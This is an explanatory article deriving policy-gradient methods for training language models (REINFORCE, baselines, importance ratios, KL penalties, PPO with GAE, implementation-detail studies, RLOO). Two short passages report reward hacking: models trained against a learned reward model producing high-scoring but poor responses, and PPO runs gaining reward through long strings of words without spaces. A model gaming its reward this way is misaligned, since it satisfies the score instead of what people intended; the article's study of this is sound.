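# From PPO to GRPO and Beyond: Which Parts of Policy-Gradient Algorithms Mattered for Language Models

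## How does a policy-gradient algorithm train a language model?

Policy-gradient algorithms are reinforcement learning methods that adjust a model's parameters to raise its average reward. A large language model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that scored well. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the model instead learns to reproduce existing text.

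Developers use policy gradients in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or a problem solver. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT, the scores approximate human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which produced reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, a program checks whether the answer is correct. Both use the same algorithms, but the usual choice changed several times between 2022 and 2026. Developers moved from PPO, which trains a second network alongside the language model, to simpler methods without one, such as RLOO and GRPO, and in 2026 they moved partly back. Almost all the public evidence on these changes comes from published and open-weight work, because the leading closed laboratories do not describe their algorithms in detail. *Reinforcement Learning from Human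 Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, treats all of these algorithms as variations on one gradient formula, which is short enough to derive here in full.

### The training loop

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so the language model is the policy. We write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with text $y$. A rollout is one complete sampled attempt, whether a single response or a long series of tool calls.

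A policy-gradient algorithm trains a language model by repeating a simple loop. It samples one or more rollouts for each prompt in a batch and scores every rollout. It then computes a gradient that raises the probability of the good rollouts and lowers that of the bad ones, takes a small step along it, and starts again with the slightly changed model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the figures for one such run. Each step for its R1-Zero model used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers each, for a total of 512 rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens (65,536 later in the run). Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

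The score can come from a reward model, a separate network that predicts what people would prefer. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes its training as binary classification. Annotators pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and the network learns to score the preferred response $y_+$ above the rejected response $y_-$. It usually minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A verifiable reward needs no such network, because a program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the submitted code against test cases.

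A reward model only approximates what people want, so enough optimization against it produces responses that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek's team had seen this in large runs, so it did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks. It used them for general helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second reinforcement learning stage, because more steps on that signal risked reward hacking.

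### From average reward to a gradient

For a given prompt, the quantity to maximize is the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x,y)] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

The sum runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. Backpropagating through the reward is no option either, since "the tests passed" has no derivative with respect to the text. A line of calculus known as the log-derivative trick gets around both problems. Because $\nabla \log f = \nabla f / f$, one can replace $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ with $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$:

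$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses that the model itself produces. Sampling a few and averaging therefore gives an unbiased estimate, one that is correct on average, and the reward enters only as a number. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

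$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Each term in the sum is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more likely after the text before it. The reward sets how far to move in that direction.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this estimator as REINFORCE, an acronym that spells out the update rule. The update is the product of a learning rate, the reward minus an offset, and the gradient of the log-probability. Williams worked with small networks of random units, but in the episodic version of his algorithm, a network acts for a fixed number of time steps and receives one reward at the end. This is also how a language model is trained when its response is graded only once it is complete.

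### Why subtract a baseline?

The offset in Williams's rule is the baseline, a reference value $b$ that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. The difference $R - b$ is the advantage. It is positive when a rollout did better than the reference and negative when it did worse. Subtracting $b$ looks as though it should change the answer, but on average it does not, as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled response:

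$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities sum to one, so trying to raise them all by the same proportion leaves them unchanged. The baseline may depend on the prompt, because the prompt is fixed before sampling. If the baseline depended on $y$, we could not factor it out of the sum, and the proof would fail.

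What the baseline does change is the noise. Write $g$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The variance of the estimate is $\mathbb{E}[\|g\|^2 (R-b)^2]$ minus a term without $b$ in it, so it is a parabola in $b$. Its minimum lies at

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\|g\|^2 R]}{\mathbb{E}[\|g\|^2]},$$

an average of the rewards that gives more weight to responses with large gradients. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) contains this result for whole responses, and a theorem in *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) gives the price of missing the minimum: any other baseline adds exactly $\mathbb{E}[\|g\|^2]\,(b - b^*)^2$ to the variance. Having no baseline means $b = 0$. It follows that a baseline reduces noise only if it lies closer to $b^*$ than zero does, and that a bad one makes things worse.

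The usual baseline is the plain expected reward, and some accounts, including *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026), describe it as the one that minimizes variance. That is exactly true only when gradient size and reward are uncorrelated. A baseline usually reduces variance, but it can also increase it, as a toy problem shows. Suppose a model has two possible answers, a right one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0, and a single parameter, the log-odds of the right answer, controls its probability $p$. With baseline $b$, the variance of the gradient estimate is $p(1-p)\,(b - (1-p))^2$. At $p = 0.25$, subtracting the expected reward of 0.25 cuts the variance from about 0.105 to 0.047. At $p = 0.9$, subtracting the expected reward of 0.9 raises it from 0.0009 to about 0.058. Subtracting the expected reward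 reduces variance when $p$ is below $2/3$ and increases it when $p$ is above. Real models have billions of parameters and far more than two possible answers, so these numbers do not carry over to them.

Besides variance, a baseline can affect which action the policy settles on. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared baselines that differ in value but produce identical variance. It used natural policy gradient, a rescaled version of the method, on a problem with three actions whose rewards were 1, 0.7 and 0. With a baseline half a unit below $b^*$, some runs settled permanently on the second-best action. With a baseline half a unit above $b^*$, all 15 plotted runs reached the best action. The low baseline does worse because it gives almost any sampled action a positive advantage, so the update makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever it happened to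 do. Using the expected reward as the baseline also led every plotted run to the best action, although its variance was not the lowest. This is perhaps a better reason for using the expected reward, the usual choice, than the variance argument, though it too rests on very small problems.

### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose the model samples four responses to a mathematics problem, and only response A is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. For each response, the table gives the number that multiplies the gradient of every token.

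| Response | Reward | No baseline | Mean (0.25) subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | +0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

Without a baseline, only the tokens in response A affect the update, although the other three responses take just as much compute to generate. Subtracting the mean reward makes the advantages sum to zero, and the update then raises the probability of A's tokens and lowers that of the tokens in B, C and D.

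Every token in a response gets the same signal. Training therefore raises the probability of A's filler phrases along with that of its decisive step, and also of any mistake that A later corrected. If B was sound until an arithmetic slip in its last line, training lowers the probability of the sound part too. Mishra and colleagues call this a failure of credit assignment, because the method identifies which rollouts were good but not which tokens made them good. The errors partly cancel over many samples, since harmless phrases appear in both right and wrong answers.

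The mean of 0.25 includes A's own reward, so the baseline depends on the sampled response and the proof above does not strictly apply. RLOO avoids this by comparing each response's reward with the average of the others. A's baseline is then 0 and its advantage is 1, while each wrong response has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. These advantages are 4/3 times those in the last column. With $K$ responses, the factor is $K/(K-1)$ for every response, so including a response's own reward only shrinks the gradient by a constant factor, which a larger learning rate can offset.

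If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A group-mean baseline therefore limits learning to prompts that the model solves only some of the time.

### One action or many?

Policy-gradient algorithms apply reinforcement learning to a language model in one of two ways. Some treat each token as an action, so the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each action appends a token. Others treat the whole response as a single action, which makes each prompt a one-shot choice, known in reinforcement learning as a bandit problem.

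In the four-response example, treating the whole response as one action gives the same gradient as treating each token as an action. Response A's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so weighting the gradient of each token's log-probability by 0.75 is the same as weighting the gradient of the whole response's log-probability by 0.75. The two views differ once the weight varies from token to token. Treating tokens as actions allows a baseline that changes along the response, such as the prediction of a critic, a second trained network that estimates the expected reward from a partial rollout. The proof of unbiasedness still holds when applied to the next-token probabilities at each position.

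Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the token view is unnecessary in RLHF because only complete responses earn a true reward. This argument is weaker for agents, because a model that searches the web, runs code and reads the output takes steps with separate consequences. Lambert expects that standard tools for sequential problems, such as discounting later rewards, may become relevant again for agents.

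### On-policy data, off-policy data and the importance ratio

The derivation of REINFORCE assumes that the rollouts came from the same model that is about to be updated. Such data is called on-policy, while data from an older or numerically different version of the model is called off-policy. In practice, nearly all training data is at least slightly off-policy. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two causes. The first is staleness, which arises because generating text is slow, so developers sample a large batch and take several gradient steps on it. R1-Zero's training sampled 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches, so the model had already changed 15 times by the last mini-batch. The second is that separate programs usually handle generation and training, and their arithmetic differs enough that the same parameters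 yield slightly different probabilities.

The standard correction is to multiply by the importance ratio, a token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

If a token had probability 0.20 at sampling time and has 0.24 now, its ratio is 1.2 and it counts for 20% more. The exact correction for a whole response is the product of all its token ratios, which is hard to use because small changes compound. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000, and that response would outweigh the rest of the batch.

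Practical systems therefore weight each token by its own ratio alone. Zheng and colleagues show that this is a valid approximation when the ratios are close to one. If we write each ratio as $1 + \delta_t$, then for small $\delta_t$ the product is approximately $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$, and the gradient of that sum is exactly the gradient with single-token ratios. With 1,000 tokens and a shift of 0.01% each, the approximation gives 1.1 and the true product is 1.105. With a shift of 1% each, the approximation gives 11 and the true product is about 21,000. As the two policies diverge, the gradient becomes biased and training can become unstable, a problem that *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) also addresses. Most of the newer algorithms use clipping to limit the effect of tokens whose ratio has moved too far from one.

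### The KL penalty

Many recipes also discourage the policy from drifting away from a reference model, typically a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. They maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy assigns more probability to text that is improbable under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reference model differs from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy in the importance ratio, in that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is updated with every new batch of rollouts.

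The penalty matters a good deal with a learned reward model because, as Ahmadian and colleagues note, the language model's text loses coherence without it. There is less to exploit when the reward comes from checking for correct answers, and many RLVR recipes weaken the penalty or drop it. *DeepSeek-R1* lists a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and a reference model that the team replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps, although Lambert, in *Lecture 3* of his course on post-training, cites DeepSeek-R1 as an example of dropping the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for keeping the penalty in long runs, where it helped preserve variety in the outputs when combined with periodic resets of the reference model.

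Algorithms can't compute the divergence exactly, so they estimate it from the sampled tokens and either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss as a separate term. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined two common estimators in both positions and found that only one of the four combinations, the plain log-ratio in the reward, gives the correct gradient on average. The same log-ratio in the loss has an expected gradient of zero, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, so it adds noise without restraining the model. In experiments training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, putting the log-ratio in the loss was often unstable. GRPO puts the other estimator in the loss, which trained stably despite its bias, but the log-ratio in the reward produced better models.

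### Where the algorithms differ

Lambert, in *Language model reinforcement learning at a glance*, sets the loss functions of the main algorithms side by side, and every one of them multiplies a measure of advantage by a term that raises or lowers token probabilities. They differ in a handful of parts, to which one should add the choice of prompts, since no loss formula shows it:

- The baseline can be the average reward of the other responses to the prompt (RLOO), the average of the whole group (GRPO) or a critic's prediction (PPO).
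- The limit on updates is usually some form of clipping. It can act on single tokens or on whole responses, and it can either remove a token's gradient or merely cap its weight.
- Normalization means rescaling the advantages after subtracting the baseline, for example by dividing them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
- Loss aggregation is the rule for averaging token losses. Averaging within each response first gives a token in a short response more weight than one in a long response, whereas a single average over the batch weights all tokens equally.
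- The KL penalty can sit in the reward or in the loss, with a large coefficient, a small one or none.
- The choice of prompts determines how many groups contain both successes and failures, and so how much of the sampling produces any gradient at all.

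## Why did language model training start with PPO?

OpenAI introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in 2017 to train simulated robots and game-playing agents. Two years later, its researchers began fine-tuning language models on human preferences, and they used the algorithm they already had. PPO's design is easier to understand with its original uses in mind.

### The step-size problem

A policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the parameters, but not how far to change them. In supervised learning, a step that is too large does limited harm because the next batch comes from the same fixed dataset. But a reinforcement learning policy produces its own data. If one bad update teaches a simulated robot to fall over, the next batch will consist mostly of falls and contain little that could help the robot relearn to walk.

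Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, looked for a step length that is safe to take. They proved a lower bound on the new policy's performance: the level that the old policy's data predict for it, minus $C$ times the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. Maximizing this bound at every step can never make the policy worse. The trouble is the size of $C = 4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. Here $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage in absolute value, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number by which the algorithm shrinks a reward for every step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is about $40{,}000\,\epsilon$, and the steps become very small. The practical algorithm, TRPO, therefore drops the penalty and puts a limit $\delta$ on the average divergence:

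$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t \hat{A}_t\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big] \le \delta,$$

where $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio and $\hat{A}_t$ the estimated advantage. The policies within the limit form the trust region. With this method, networks of tens of thousands of parameters learned to swim, hop and walk in simulation and to play Atari games from the screen image.

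TRPO has to solve a constrained problem at every step, which requires information about curvature as well as the gradient. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) proposes a method designed to be as reliable as TRPO while using only ordinary gradient steps, and to take many of these steps on each batch of experience. The method clips the importance ratio inside the objective, which takes only a few lines of code.

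"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the best average score over the whole of training in 30. Over the last 100 episodes, an older and more complicated method called ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19, so PPO's advantage on Atari was fast learning and simplicity more than final performance.

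### From robots to language

Ziegler and colleagues used PPO in OpenAI's first RLHF paper, in 2019, for tasks such as continuing a text in a given style. Alec Radford co-wrote both that paper and the PPO paper. Others later used the code as a reference, and Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) rebuilt it in current software in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Stiennon and colleagues followed in 2020 with models that summarize Reddit posts. InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, extended the recipe (supervised fine-tuning on human examples, then reward modeling, then PPO) to many kinds of instructions.

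In *Lecture 4* of his course, Lambert explains that language model training started with PPO because it was by far the most developed and best understood reinforcement learning method at the time. Outside language models, it also performed far better than REINFORCE. These were good reasons to try PPO first, but the evidence came from robots and games. A robot controller starts from random weights, whereas a language model can already write sensible text when reinforcement learning begins, so it may need less protection from bad updates. Ahmadian and colleagues later tested this idea by removing parts of PPO.

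### One PPO step

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes an open reproduction of the 2020 summarization system. In its setup, the policy writes summaries of 512 Reddit posts at each step. The program stores the log-probability of every token under $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and the critic's prediction $V(s_t)$ at every position, where $s_t$ is all the text before token $y_t$.

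Scoring comes next. The reward model gives a single number $R$ for the finished summary. The KL penalty enters token by token, so the reward at position $t$ is

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

with $R$ added at the last token. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05.

The program then has to turn these rewards into an advantage for each token. PPO normally does this with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed to teach simulated two- and four-legged robots to run. A robot's motor command may pay off only many steps later, and by then the effects of many other commands have mixed with its own. The critic shortens the wait, because a change in its prediction is an immediate sign that something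 went better or worse than expected. The change at one step is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with $V = 0$ after the last token. GAE adds up the current change and all later ones, giving less weight to those further away:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the estimate looks. At $\lambda = 0$, only the first term survives and $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t$. The estimate then has little noise, since it contains one step's worth of chance, but it is only as good as the critic. Using the critic's own later predictions in place of the final reward in this way is called bootstrapping. At $\lambda = 1$, each intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the first:

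$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l r_{t+l} - V(s_t).$$

This is the actual discounted return minus a baseline, so a poor critic cannot bias it, but it includes the noise from everything that happens after token $y_t$. Values in between reduce this noise but allow some bias from the critic.

For example, suppose a wrong answer is four tokens long, with a final reward of 0, no KL penalty and $\gamma = 1$. The critic initially predicts a 0.5 chance of success. The first token leaves this prediction unchanged, the second raises it to 0.8, and the third, a mistake, lowers it to 0.2.

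| Token | Prediction before it | $\delta_t$ ($\lambda = 0$) | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.43 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.45 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.79 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At $\lambda = 0$, the good second token gets a positive advantage even though the answer failed, and the slip gets most of the negative advantage. This finer credit assignment depends entirely on the critic's value estimate dropping at the slip. At $\lambda = 1$, all four tokens get a negative advantage, though the slip's is still the most negative.

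Huang and colleagues used $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the value of $\lambda$ that the 2017 paper used for robots and Atari games. In a short response, this is close to $\lambda = 1$, as the table shows, but the difference grows with length. Their summaries had at most 53 tokens. At that length, an unexpected reward at the last token counts toward the first token's advantage with a weight of $0.95^{52}$, or about 0.07. With 1,000 tokens, the weight is below $10^{-22}$, so the first token is in effect trained on the critic's predictions alone.

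### The clipped updates

With the advantages fixed, PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch to maximize

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token had a probability of 0.20 when it was sampled and its advantage is positive, raising its probability increases the objective until the probability reaches 0.24. Beyond that, the token's term is constant and contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, the term becomes constant once the probability has fallen to 0.16.

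The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. Suppose the advantage is positive but updates for other tokens have lowered this token's probability to 0.14, a ratio of 0.7. The unclipped term is then smaller than the clipped one, so the minimum selects it, and its gradient can raise the probability again in the next step. Clipping on both sides without the minimum would remove that gradient.

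Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability ratio further outside the clipping range, but it does not bring back a ratio that is already outside. It also has no effect on the first gradient step on each batch, when every ratio equals one. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch without splitting it into smaller ones, so clipping could affect only three of the four updates. Lambert points out that with a single pass over an undivided batch, PPO is a plain policy gradient with GAE.

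The program updates the critic alongside the policy. It trains the critic to minimize the squared error between its current prediction at each position and $\hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$, the advantage estimate plus the critic's prediction at sampling time. After the last pass, the updated policy generates the next batch. Huang and colleagues repeated this cycle until the policy had generated a million summaries.

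### Four models in memory

A PPO step for RLHF uses four networks, each often as large as the language model. Training updates the policy and the critic, while the reference model and the reward model stay frozen. In Lambert's example, a model with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes about 14 GB. Four copies take about 56 GB, which fills most of an 80 GB accelerator before training begins.

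The two networks in training need far more memory than the two frozen ones. Each trained network needs a gradient for every parameter, and the standard optimizer, Adam, also keeps two running averages per parameter. At 32 bits each, those averages alone add 56 GB for a 7-billion-parameter network. A critic as large as the policy therefore roughly doubles the training memory, whereas a frozen model adds only its weights. Frozen models are also easier to store off the accelerators. For their largest policy, with 6.9 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues kept the reference and reward models in ordinary computer memory and moved them to the accelerators when needed.

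The policy and critic can share one network with two outputs, which saves most of the compute and memory the critic would otherwise need. In robotics and games, sharing gave mixed results, probably because training the shared parameters on one objective can interfere with the other. The critic also needs its own training settings and sensible initial weights. For these reasons, the critic was the obvious part to remove for anyone who wanted an algorithm that used less compute and memory.

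### How much of PPO's success came from the code?

By 2020, researchers had reason to doubt that PPO's published description explained its results. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) compared the PPO paper with OpenAI's code and found nine additions that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. One was reward scaling, which divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. Others included a special initialization of the network weights and a learning rate that falls during training.

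They first tested all 16 on/off combinations of four of these details, training five agents for each combination at the best learning rate they found. Reward scaling, initialization and the falling learning rate each made a clear difference, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest scores. The fourth detail, clipping the critic's updates, showed no such benefit.

In their main experiment, Engstrom and colleagues separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the additions. They removed the additions from PPO but kept its clipped objective, and they gave TRPO additions comparable to PPO's. They trained at least 80 agents for each entry below, on three simulated walking and hopping tasks. The last row shows PPO without clipping, with the best combination of details they found in a search.

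| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO, without details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO, with details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO, without details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO, with details, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Full PPO beats plain TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without the details, PPO trails plain TRPO by 56 points on Walker2d and leads by only 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. By this measure, the clipped objective accounts for none of the gain on Walker2d, a fifth on Hopper and two fifths on Humanoid, and the details account for the rest. When both algorithms have the details, TRPO wins on Humanoid, though this comparison somewhat favors TRPO because its details came from a search while PPO used OpenAI's standard set.

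The row without clipping seems to contradict the score of −0.39 from 2017, but a difference in learning rates may explain this. The 2017 test kept the learning rate at 0.0003 for every variant and tuned only the strength of the clipping or the penalty. Engstrom and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, and the best values for unclipped PPO were five to eight times smaller than for the standard version. Clipping may have mattered in 2017 mostly because it kept large steps from ruining training. If so, a smaller learning rate can partly replace it.

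The additions also changed how PPO behaved. Its largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the clipping limit with or without them. The average KL divergence between successive policies stayed modest in both versions, but without the additions it kept rising through training, while in full PPO it peaked halfway and then fell. So the additions helped keep the policy close to its predecessor, which is what clipping was designed to do.

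These experiments used networks with two layers of 64 units. Some of the details, such as normalizing a robot's sensor readings, have no counterpart in a language model, so the percentages do not apply to language models. It is still difficult, though, to tell which component of a language model's training algorithm deserves credit for the results.

### Two catalogues of details

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Huang et al., 2022), a post on the ICLR Blog Track, lists the details needed to reproduce OpenAI's PPO code. Thirteen apply to any task, and the rest apply to Atari games, robots or particular network designs. One detail is a small constant in the Adam optimizer, which OpenAI set to $10^{-5}$ without mentioning it in the paper or making it adjustable.

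Even the original PPO code changed between versions, so it didn't provide a fixed standard. On the Atari game Breakout, the version behind the 2017 paper scored 275, a 2018 revision scored 114, and the final 2020 version scored 409 when run for the catalogue. These scores come from separate evaluations, so test conditions may explain some of the spread. But other libraries that closely copied the final version also report about 400.

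The catalogue was compiled for faithful reproduction, without testing each detail, so a detail's inclusion does not mean that it helps. For instance, the catalogue includes clipping the critic's updates, although Engstrom and colleagues had found no benefit and a larger study by Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that it hurt. Lambert still includes this clipping in his example code for language models.

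Huang and a different group of colleagues published the 2024 catalogue for RLHF, which lists 25 details covering the data, the reward model and PPO. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones almost 80% of the time.

Several of their details concern the meeting point between PPO and a language model:

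- The critic starts as a copy of the reward model. This puts its predictions on roughly the right scale at the end of a response, but the reward model learned to score only the end-of-text token, and its outputs elsewhere are mostly meaningless negative numbers. In one example they ran from −4.87 at the first token to 0.65 at the last. The critic has to learn the earlier positions during PPO. Starting instead from the fine-tuned language model with a random output layer is cheaper, according to Lambert, but makes early training unstable, and some developers train the critic alone for a while before the first policy update.
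- Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, must be off. Otherwise two passes over the same text give different probabilities, and the importance ratios differ from one before the policy has changed at all.
- A summary without an end-of-text token gets a fixed score of −1, since the reward model has no valid score for it. This also teaches the policy to stop.

The group also tested reward whitening, which divides the rewards by their standard deviation in the batch and resembles the reward scaling in the robotics code. Models trained with whitening won fewer comparisons, but they also wrote shorter summaries, and the judge tended to favor long ones. Among summaries of similar length, models trained with and without whitening did about equally well, so the lower overall win rate mostly reflected whitening's effect on length.

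Chance also affected the results. Two runs of the 1-billion-parameter model used the same code and settings as the runs that worked, but drifted far from the reference model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. They earned more reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, by producing long strings of words without spaces, but the judge preferred their output less than 20% of the time.

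PPO is better understood as a family of implementations than as a single algorithm. An experiment that compares a new method with PPO tests it against one member of that family, and the result may depend on how the critic was initialized, which $\lambda$ it used and whether the learning rate suited both methods. PPO with a badly initialized critic can do worse than a method without a critic, but that would be weak evidence about how useful a good critic is.

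## Did REINFORCE and RLOO show that the critic was unnecessary?

In 2024 Ahmadian and colleagues removed parts of PPO until only REINFORCE remained, and tested how well RLHF worked without them. REINFORCE and RLOO, which have no critic, beat PPO on every dataset and model they tried. This is good evidence that RLHF on short responses can work without a critic, but much weaker evidence that a well-trained critic adds nothing, because most of PPO's deficit had causes other than the critic and their PPO did worse than other groups' PPO.

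### The case against the critic

Bootstrapping from a critic reduces noise in the gradient but adds some bias. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the reduction isn't worth the bias for a language model that has already gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Such a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, so its gradients should be fairly stable anyway. They measured this concentration in a fine-tuned Llama model with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. After the first token of a response, the most likely next token had about 60% of the probability on average, and the top 16 together had more than 90%. They point out that earlier reports of REINFORCE failing on language came from models with random or weak starting weights.

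Concentrating probability on a few tokens reduces gradient noise, but that probably doesn't explain on its own why REINFORCE works here. The size of the reduction can be roughly calculated. The gradient of a sampled token's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores has an average squared size of $1 - \sum_v p_v^2$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. For a policy that picks uniformly among 32,000 tokens, this is almost 1. The sum $\sum_v p_v^2$ can't exceed the largest single probability, so if the top token's probability averages 60%, the squared gradient still averages at least 0.4. Concentration therefore reduces this source of noise by a factor of 2.5 at most.

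Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) also argue that a critic has less to predict in language generation. When a robot moves its arm, chance affects what happens next and a critic averages over that chance, but when a language model adds a token, the next state is just the old text plus the token. Since the reward also comes only at the end, they treat the whole response as one action. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had made a similar case some months earlier, and added that responses are quick to generate. A game of StarCraft II can take an hour, so a quick prediction of the outcome is useful. A model with up to 7 billion parameters usually finishes a response within ten seconds, so one can generate another response and score it instead.

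### Baselines without a critic

The cheapest replacement for the critic is a moving average of all rewards so far in training. Ahmadian and colleagues call this version REINFORCE with baseline. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, instead samples $K$ responses to each prompt and estimates the gradient as

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(x,y_j)\Big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

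$R$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for the whole response. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3. The estimate is unbiased because each response's baseline excludes its own reward.

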